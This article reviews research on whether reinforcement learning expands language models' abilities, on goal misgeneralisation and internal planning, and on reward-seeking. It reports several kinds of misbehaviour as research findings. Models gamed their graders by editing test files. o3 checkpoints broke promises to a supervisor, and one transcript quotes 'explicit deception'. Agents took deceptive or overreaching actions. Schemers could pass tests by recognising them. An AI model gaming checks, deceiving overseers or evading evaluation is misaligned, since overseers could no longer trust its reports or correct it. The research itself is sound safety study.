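Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems in a single attempt. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve all ten. After training, it might have a 90 per cent chance on seven of the problems and no chance on the other three. Its average on a single attempt rises to 63 per cent, but it can't solve more than seven problems however many attempts it gets.

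In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

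Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved from a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. They concluded that training made existing lines of reasoning more likely and added no new ones. By contrast, a model that had learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed.

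Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms. With each one, the trained model's score on one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's score on 256 attempts (pass@256). This is a demanding standard, because pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if the model could not have identified which one.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, instead attribute the fall in pass@256 to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem in one of eight attempts will almost certainly solve it in 256, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but still narrows the model's range of answers. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, their model's average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7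 per cent, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the hard benchmarks. The model would have learned nothing from these problems under GRPO. But they gave each failure a reward of −1, which made the failed answers less likely and so left more probability for others. With ordinary training, too, the model came to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. This is weaker evidence of new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. All of these experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and a single training set.

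*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. During training, the model can converge on a wrong answer to such a problem before it samples a correct one.

The effect also depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics usually lowered pass@1024 on mathematics benchmarks. On BoxNet, a task their base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with the base model's 3.24, but 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers. These strategies may not be new, because one that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be absent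 from 44 per cent of 16-answer samples. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing only the probabilities of existing strategies can raise or lower the number of problems a model solves.

Cai and colleagues got a consistent improvement. In each of three rounds, they gave each model worked solutions to twenty hard problems, half of which it had failed to solve in 256 attempts, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models, while ordinary training left it 0.5 points below. A teacher supplied the solutions, so this result partly supports Yue and colleagues, who had also found that imitation adds abilities that reinforcement learning alone does not. On the sceptical side, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's final choice of words without reshaping its internal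 representations of arithmetic errors.

The evidence better supports the claim that, in fairly small models, reinforcement learning mostly redistributes probability among strategies the models already had. The claim that it never extends what a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts is too strong. If training makes a strategy that appeared once in a million attempts appear in half of them, the model has, for practical purposes, gained a new ability. If reinforcement learning also mostly redistributes probability in larger models, it will produce planners much more easily where earlier training on human text has already supplied some planning.

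### Superhuman and still beatable

Go shows more clearly how far a system is from an optimum, because an optimal player would never lose a position that it could win. KataGo, an open-source program that learned largely by playing against itself, is stronger than the best human players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained to defeat KataGo. This opponent lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late, even when its search makes 10 million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

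Self-play may explain how such a weakness survives. If neither copy of the program tends to build or attack these rings, the mistake seldom loses a game in training. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers then added positions from the new attacks, and another attacker won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, which was making 65,536 visits per move. The first attack had won more often against the undefended program, so the extra training helped but did not remove the weakness.

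Systems with such weaknesses can still help solve very hard problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof doesn't show that training brought Claude close to an optimum, because a system far from optimal could still help solve a problem that human mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

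Success also requires different things in mathematics and Go. A mathematician needs to find a proof only once, can discard any number of failed attempts, and can use a computer to check the result. A Go program has to respond to whatever its opponent plays, and an opponent who knows the program's weakness can steer every game towards it.

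## Whether trained networks plan and hold stable goals

Success is not a reliable sign of goal-directedness, because even a superhuman Go program can lose and a fixed routine can succeed. Researchers have therefore tried to assess goal-directedness separately from success, either from behaviour alone or by looking for goals and plans inside the network.

### Measuring goal-directedness

One way to do this is to see how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, imagine a family of agents that all pursue the same utility function U with different degrees of competence. For a single choice, such an agent takes action a in situation s with probability

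π_β(a | s) = e^(βU(a, s)) / Σ e^(βU(a′, s))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The real system's score is the amount by which the best-fitting member of this family predicts its actions better than random guessing does:

score = max over β of E[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

where n is the number of available actions. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting agent does too, and its average log-probability for the mouse's actions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the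 score reflects how strongly the behaviour depends on the cheese, in either direction.

The score depends on which goals the researchers consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, which is the same problem Shah's twitching robot illustrates. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over states of the world instead of actions. They accept that scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. The score also covers only the situations in which they observe the system, so it cannot distinguish our two robots while the charger stays in the same place.

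A low score could come from weak pursuit or from a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual − random) / (best possible with the model's abilities − random)

The researchers gave language models tasks with three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with a typical error of 10 per cent. They separately asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate how tall a tower it should be able to build. If towers made from random pairs averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the model's actual towers 16.5, its goal-directedness would be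 0.75.

Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what its abilities allowed.

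This is good evidence that the models did not use their full capabilities, but the reason is less clear. Developers may have trained them to finish quickly and keep their answers short, so a single measurement could reflect a compromise between two goals. The method also assumes that a model understands how the steps of a task fit together. Everitt and colleagues used models available in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the scores may not apply to current systems.

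Rajcic and Søgaard think such scores only express how well a formal model fits the system. They also object to searching for goals inside the network, because two networks may implement the same goal in completely different ways and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could have learned to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify a network's task from its raw weights. But these networks only sorted data points into classes. Even if researchers can't read a goal from a network's weights, they may be able to read it from the network's activity while it pursues that goal.

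The objection to behavioural scores is partly right, and MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But researchers can separate two candidate goals, as with the charger, and see which one the system heads for.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system, in situations unlike those it was trained on, competently pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. Researchers first demonstrated it by separating possible goals that had coincided during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the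 agent still got past the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. It missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see it would have, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

Another of their agents learned to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

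To find out what the CoinRun agent was heading for, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so its goal seems to have been to move right, not to reach the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest values just in front of the wall. Two parts of the system had thus learned different things from the same reward, and it isn't obvious which should count as the system's goal. Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and an agent can keep moving right without searching through plans.

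More varied training helps if it varies the right feature, which here is the coin's position. The levels already differed in layout, which taught the agent to get past new obstacles but not to look for the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

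Sometimes the training reward fits more than one goal equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, and *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in a simpler maze. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's biases or from how the images represented the objects.

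Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that imperfect optimisation makes misgeneralisation more likely. Suppose a mouse receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 per cent of mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner has an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore produce a mouse that pursues the corner instead of the cheese. In their experiments with ordinary training, the cheese had to be away from the corner in about 10 per cent of mazes before the mouse reliably pursued it. When the cheese was usually at a dish instead of in the corner, it had to be away from the dish in only 1 per cent of mazes.

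Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the policy has the most regret, which is the best possible reward minus the reward the policy gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice in those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the optimum is within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the mazes. The proof assumes an ideal adversary that always finds the worst mazes. In practice, every version they tried worked when the cheese was away from the corner in 1 per cent of mazes. In a task with keys and chests, however, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of regret were unreliable. The method also needs the reward to be correct in the rare mazes, which may be hard for developers to guarantee in more complicated tasks.

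### What maze agents prefer after training

These experiments compared only a few candidate goals, but *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) mapped agents' preferences over many objects. The agents saw 8 × 8 mazes as images and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The twelve goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents.

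They then tested the agents in mazes that contained two objects. With an extra colour and two extra shapes, there were 24 objects and therefore 276 pairs, and each agent met each pair 100 times. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score V, using the Elo system that rates chess players. Ignoring runs that reach neither object, the probability that the agent goes to A instead of B is

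P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object that leads another by 200 points should win 76 per cent of the time. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A should beat C 91 per cent of the time, so no set of scores could fit an agent with circular preferences. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent reached the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. This is an average over almost 300 agents, including others that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

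Training did not require the 108 agents to be so consistent. They had never seen two objects together, so an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would not have lost any reward. This means the pressure towards coherence that Grace describes could not have acted on them. The explanation may be simple, as it was for the fruit flies' consistent choice of mates. If a network responds to features such as redness or a cross shape, and the agent heads for whichever object produces the strongest response, it will rank objects consistently without any further mechanism. Coherent preferences, in the sense of choices that fit one set of scores, are therefore weak evidence that a system plans.

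The preferences also depended on the agents' whole training history. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses but kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds. Another agent, trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, came to value red more but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain such patterns with a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In a simplified version, the value of an object is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape. All weights start at zero, and training raises the two weights of the goal object equally until its value reaches a target, for example 2:

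| Training history | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The weights for blue and diamond persist because later training on a red cross never changes them. After training on a red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 1, so the agent learns less about crosses. The order of training matters only when the two goals share a feature, which is roughly what Brown and Young observed.

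Brown and Young's full model lets some features have more influence than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It describes all 298 agents with 57 fitted constants, and each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. They measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction. On training histories held back from fitting, the error was 0.153, against 0.368 for a guess that treats every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207, so the earlier stage matters. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.155.

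It is hard to know how far these results apply beyond mazes. Brown and Young used one architecture and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Shape usually influenced their agents more than colour, while Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, so even this result doesn't carry over from one maze to another. The persistence of early goals may be more general, because training doesn't systematically remove a tendency that doesn't reduce reward, and language models are also trained in several stages. But a language model's goals may not divide into features as neatly as a red cross divides into colour and shape, so they are likely to be much harder to predict from its training history.

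### Plans inside chess and Sokoban networks

An agent could have consistent preferences and achieve its goals without planning. To show that a network plans, researchers need to find a representation of future actions inside it, then show that changing this representation changes what the network does.

In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program, using only the neural network that proposes moves, without the explicit search that normally accompanies it. They trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's internal activity. In positions where the network rated a single line of play as best, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

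A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Jenner and colleagues also replaced the network's activity on one square of the board with activity from a slightly altered position that called for a different move. On most squares this had little effect. On the square where the later move would land, it often made the network much less likely to find the right immediate move. Blocking the flow of information from that square to the destination of the immediate move also severely impaired its performance. Leela's network therefore looks ahead, but it had learned by imitating the results of the program's explicit search, so training directly rewarded it for anticipating what a search would find.

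Networks can also learn to plan without a search algorithm to imitate. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning. From the agent's activity, simple probes could predict how it would later approach each square and which way it would push a box off it. The agent built these plans over several rounds of computation, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. To change the agent's plan in levels with a short route and a long one, the researchers added the activity pattern that represented the long route, and the agent usually took that route.

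Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found similar plans in a network of the same design, and could control the agent's later moves by changing the network's internal state. In complex levels the agent sometimes walked in circles first, which gave the network more time to compute. They later traced part of the mechanism. Particular groups of units encode the planned direction for each square, and the strength of their activity determines which of several competing routes the network keeps.

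These interventions are much stronger evidence of planning than successful play is. They support Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training can find a search procedure, at least in a game where careless moves can make a puzzle unsolvable and for a network designed to compute in repeated rounds. But a mesa-optimiser also needs an explicitly represented objective. The activity that determines which route the network takes could represent one, though it may only reflect how promising a route looks in Sokoban.

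### A language model in a grid world

Plans are harder to find in a language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B could move through grids to a goal square. The model was given the entire grid as text and reasoned before each step. On average, 97.3 per cent of its steps were optimal in grids of 7 × 7 squares, but only 78.7 per cent in grids of 15 × 15. Walls also lowered the figure, to 66.6 per cent in the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

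The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, although it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent. Of its few wrong steps, 75 per cent led towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Unlike Langosco and colleagues' key collector, the model usually left the key alone when fetching it meant a detour.

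Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. They identified up to about three quarters of the squares correctly and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. Another probe predicted the model's next step correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It predicted all of the next five steps correctly at most 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time, but this is a weak baseline because many paths contain straight stretches that are easy to guess.

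The evidence that the model uses this map is weaker than in chess or Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid with the model or the goal in a different position. This changed the model's choice of step only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing it in a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model may store the map in many places, so that changing one is not enough, or the probes may have found information that the model doesn't use to choose its steps.

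### Weak pursuit or lack of ability

A failure is a sign of partial goal-directedness only if the system could have done better with the abilities and information it had. When a language model measures a block carefully when that is its only task but carelessly while building a tower, it is only partly pursuing the goal of building the tower. A detour to a useless key is a similar case, because the model that makes it can walk to a goal almost perfectly in the same kind of grid. The CoinRun agent is different because it is skilled and persistent but pursues something other than the coin.

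The model's lower accuracy in large grids is probably due mostly to a lack of ability. Arghal and colleagues argue that a step can be wrong in the real grid but right on the model's inaccurate map of it, and found that 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong steps were optimal on the map they had decoded. This is the right comparison, but the figure is hard to interpret because two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal in a fairly open grid, so many steps would look right by chance even on a badly wrong map.

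A more direct test would make the task easier without changing the goal, for example by printing the shortest route next to the grid. A model that had failed for lack of ability should then follow that route, even in the largest grids. If it still made detours to pick up keys, it would be pursuing the goal only partially.

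## Whether reinforcement learning makes language models pursue reward

A language model can do well on every training task while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, just as the CoinRun agent learned to move right instead of looking for the coin. One such goal is the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model with this goal behaves just like one with the intended goal.

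### Three kinds of motive that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to predict which motives training will favour. They start from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions, perhaps only in certain situations. A pattern might be as simple as a link from seeing rubbish to picking it up. It has influence to the extent that the AI would act differently without it. One way to measure this is to remove the pattern and compare the action probabilities:

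influence = Σ p₀(a) log( p₀(a) / p(a) )

Here p(a) is the probability of action a in the intact model, and p₀(a) is its probability without the pattern. Suppose a robot picks up rubbish 90 per cent of the time, but would do so only 50 per cent of the time without the pattern. The pattern's influence is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If removing the pattern made no difference, its influence would be zero.

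Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that cause rewarded actions. Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some result X. X can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one. They use the word to describe behaviour, not mechanism, and acknowledge that it can describe any behaviour, including that of Shah's twitching robot. They consider this an advantage because it lets them compare goals and habits within one model.

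Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose there are ten tests, one of which is faulty and accepts only wrong code, and the reward model gives one point for clear code and another for a confident tone. Several motives then lead to the same reward:

| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Reward |
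|---|---|---|---|
| To write the code the developers intended | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| To get reward | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| To gain power after training | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| To pass any test and to sound clear and confident | 10 | 2 | 12 |

An agent that wants reward is an example of what Mallen and Shlegeris call a fitness-seeker, which aims to be selected or to achieve something that directly causes selection. A schemer aims at a consequence of being selected. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future will want power, so it has a reason to earn reward now and keep its influence. The agent in the last row has a "kludge" of narrower drives that together produce the best behaviour in training. This kludge resembles the collection of drives that shard theory predicts.

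These agents may behave very differently once circumstances change. If developers credibly offered a model a high reward for doing something harmful, a reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that they would then try to train this tendency out of it. A fitness-seeker that wanted lasting influence would decline, and so might a schemer. An agent with a kludge of drives would do whatever those drives favoured.

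An agent with the intended motive earns less than the others only because the reward is flawed. Developers can fix the tests or change their instructions during training to match what they reward. If they tell the agent to pass every test, including faulty ones, and to sound confident, an agent that follows instructions also earns 12.

### Which motives training is likely to produce

Mallen and Shlegeris expect varied training to favour reward-seeking and scheming over a kludge of narrow drives. When an agent meets a new kind of task, it may have no drive that suits the task but still work out what will earn reward. Training then strengthens whatever made it act on that knowledge. Training can strengthen a general motive on every task, but a narrow drive only on the tasks it suits. They compare this to how language models learn general patterns of text, which help with far more passages than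 memorising a single passage would.

But the training must vary in the right way, and the CoinRun agent's training did not. A developer might use thousands of programming tasks but only three kinds of grader. An agent with three drives, one for each kind of grader, could then earn close to the maximum reward on every task. The argument also depends on the agent being able to predict what a grader will reward. If it usually guesses wrong, acting on its guesses will earn no more reward than a habit would.

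Training may not produce the general motives even when they earn the most reward. Mallen and Shlegeris loosely compare the process to Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis needs both a good fit to the evidence and a reasonable prior probability. To take invented numbers, suppose that before reinforcement learning, the intended motive is 20 times as likely as reward-seeking to drive a model's behaviour. If light training favours reward-seeking by a factor of 5, the intended motive is still 4 times as likely. If heavier training favours reward-seeking by a factor of 100, reward-seeking becomes 5 times as likely. Training that stops short of the optimum therefore leaves room for motives that earn less.

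Many current models probably finish training without ever trying certain cheats that would raise their reward, so training never reinforces those cheats, and the models stay closer to the human text they first learned from. Early punishment can have a similar effect, because a model that graders penalise a few times for an obvious cheat may never try a subtler version that they would miss. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model of AI motives will be of little use if those motives depend heavily on such chance events in training, as the preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents partly did.

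Other considerations also affect the prior probabilities, in different directions. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many drives. Far more long-term aims could lead to scheming than there are forms of reward-seeking. However, a schemer has to reason from its distant aim back to the reward, which makes it slower than a reward-seeker, and narrow drives are faster than either. A schemer that only earns reward throughout training might also gradually lose its original aim and become a reward-seeker.

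Developers test models before releasing them, which adds another round of selection. Testers can catch a reward-seeker by offering it reward for bad behaviour. A schemer that recognises the test will behave well, so testing could favour schemers if developers can't detect them. There is little direct evidence of such long-term scheming so far. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2026 that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no egregious actions to gain long-term power. This fits reward-seeking or a kludge better than scheming, although a capable schemer might wait for a better opportunity.

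The behavioural selection model therefore explains why high reward is poor evidence of a system's motives, but it doesn't predict which motive training will produce. That depends mostly on prior probabilities that nobody has measured. Researchers need a test in which at least some of the three kinds of motive lead to different behaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Changing those beliefs should therefore change a reward-seeking model's behaviour. Dickinson used similar logic to test whether a rat still presses a lever for food it no longer wants.

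To change models' beliefs about what a grader prefers, Højmark and colleagues trained them on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that describe a world in which the grader has a certain preference. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how an AI behaves, so a model could not copy the behaviour from them. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may not believe the statement, or may recognise it as a test. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and submitted the code the user preferred.

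If a model learns only that the grader prefers a certain coding style, it may infer that users like that style too, and adopt it for their sake. In early experiments, models trained to please one authority made inferences of this kind. The researchers therefore taught each model that the grader and users have conflicting preferences, and made a second copy with the preferences reversed. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse.

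If R₁ is the share of programs with comprehensions from the first copy and R₂ is the share from the second, the simplest measure of reward-seeking is R₁ − R₂. A model that ignores both preferences scores about zero, and one that always follows the grader scores 1. Shares close to 0 or 100 per cent have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues also use a difference in log-odds:

Δ = log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

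They did the same with two other style choices, between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors. None of these choices has a correct answer. The documents described the preferences of the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, as well as a fictional European Union law. The law served as a control, since there is little reason for it to affect the code a model writes.

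To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, because this version had learned its role least well and the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but it means that a slight preference for the grader is not reliable evidence about any one model. Changes during training are more informative, because every checkpoint learned from the same documents.

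### Growing sensitivity to the grader in o3

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of beliefs, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

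On average, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly, whether its preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional law. When two of the other authorities conflicted, the result changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on tasks involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on programming exercises and tasks with an ethical dilemma.

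Højmark and colleagues then replaced style with honesty. In their main test, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but a supervisor will grant it the necessary rights only if it promises never to use the tool. The model can keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break the promise and finish. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. They broke the promise in the following shares of about 300 runs each:

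| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the difference was also small early in the run and large late in it.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had learned either belief, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The rate fell sharply, to 9 per cent, when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. The late checkpoint could therefore keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

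Some of the models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In a transcript that the researchers selected, a late copy writes that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but that graders usually check whether the tests pass. It decides to go ahead and writes, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor."

These results are hard to explain by fixed habits, especially the results for coding style. The belief that a grader rewards single quotation marks was new to the model, so the model had to combine it with some existing tendency to do what graders reward. That is evidence for goal-directedness in roughly the sense of Dickinson's rat experiments. It also goes beyond the CoinRun result, because the researchers changed the model's beliefs about which behaviour would achieve the goal, and its behaviour changed to match.

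### From cheating on tests to following the grader

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with a loophole. Both models, gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, learned to edit the test files instead of writing correct code. This is reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

A model could learn such a trick as a narrow habit without becoming more inclined to follow graders in general. To check this, the researchers measured how strongly the models' choice between comprehensions and loops followed the grader. After the training, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the trick, so training on a specific form of cheating seems to have strengthened a more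 general tendency, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

These figures come from one choice of style on short Python tasks. The gaps also generally grew on other tasks and for other style choices, but for Kimi K2.5 the results on the promise task were small or negative and very uncertain. The measurements are consistent with Redwood Research's separate observation that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.

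### Limits of the measurements

The o3 results come from a single training run. The checkpoints had no safety training, so we can't assume that the released o3, or any current model, would break its promise as often. Most tasks were also short and simple. A model may ignore graders in ordinary conversation but reason about them a great deal in a programming environment that resembles its training, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of tasks.

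The method may also change more than a model's beliefs. The researchers did not broadly compare the model trained on the documents with the original on unrelated tasks. Nearly all the rates come from one training run per setting. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with an earlier version of the method, the rates stayed within about 6 points of one another, but the repetitions shared most of their documents. Random variation of this size could not explain the 78-point difference.

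A model that has learned both preferences may recall only one during a task. In one published transcript, a late checkpoint recalls that the grader prefers single quotation marks but not that leadership prefers double ones. It acts on a belief about the grader, but it isn't knowingly choosing the grader over leadership. Later checkpoints might also absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and concluded that none adequately explains the rise.

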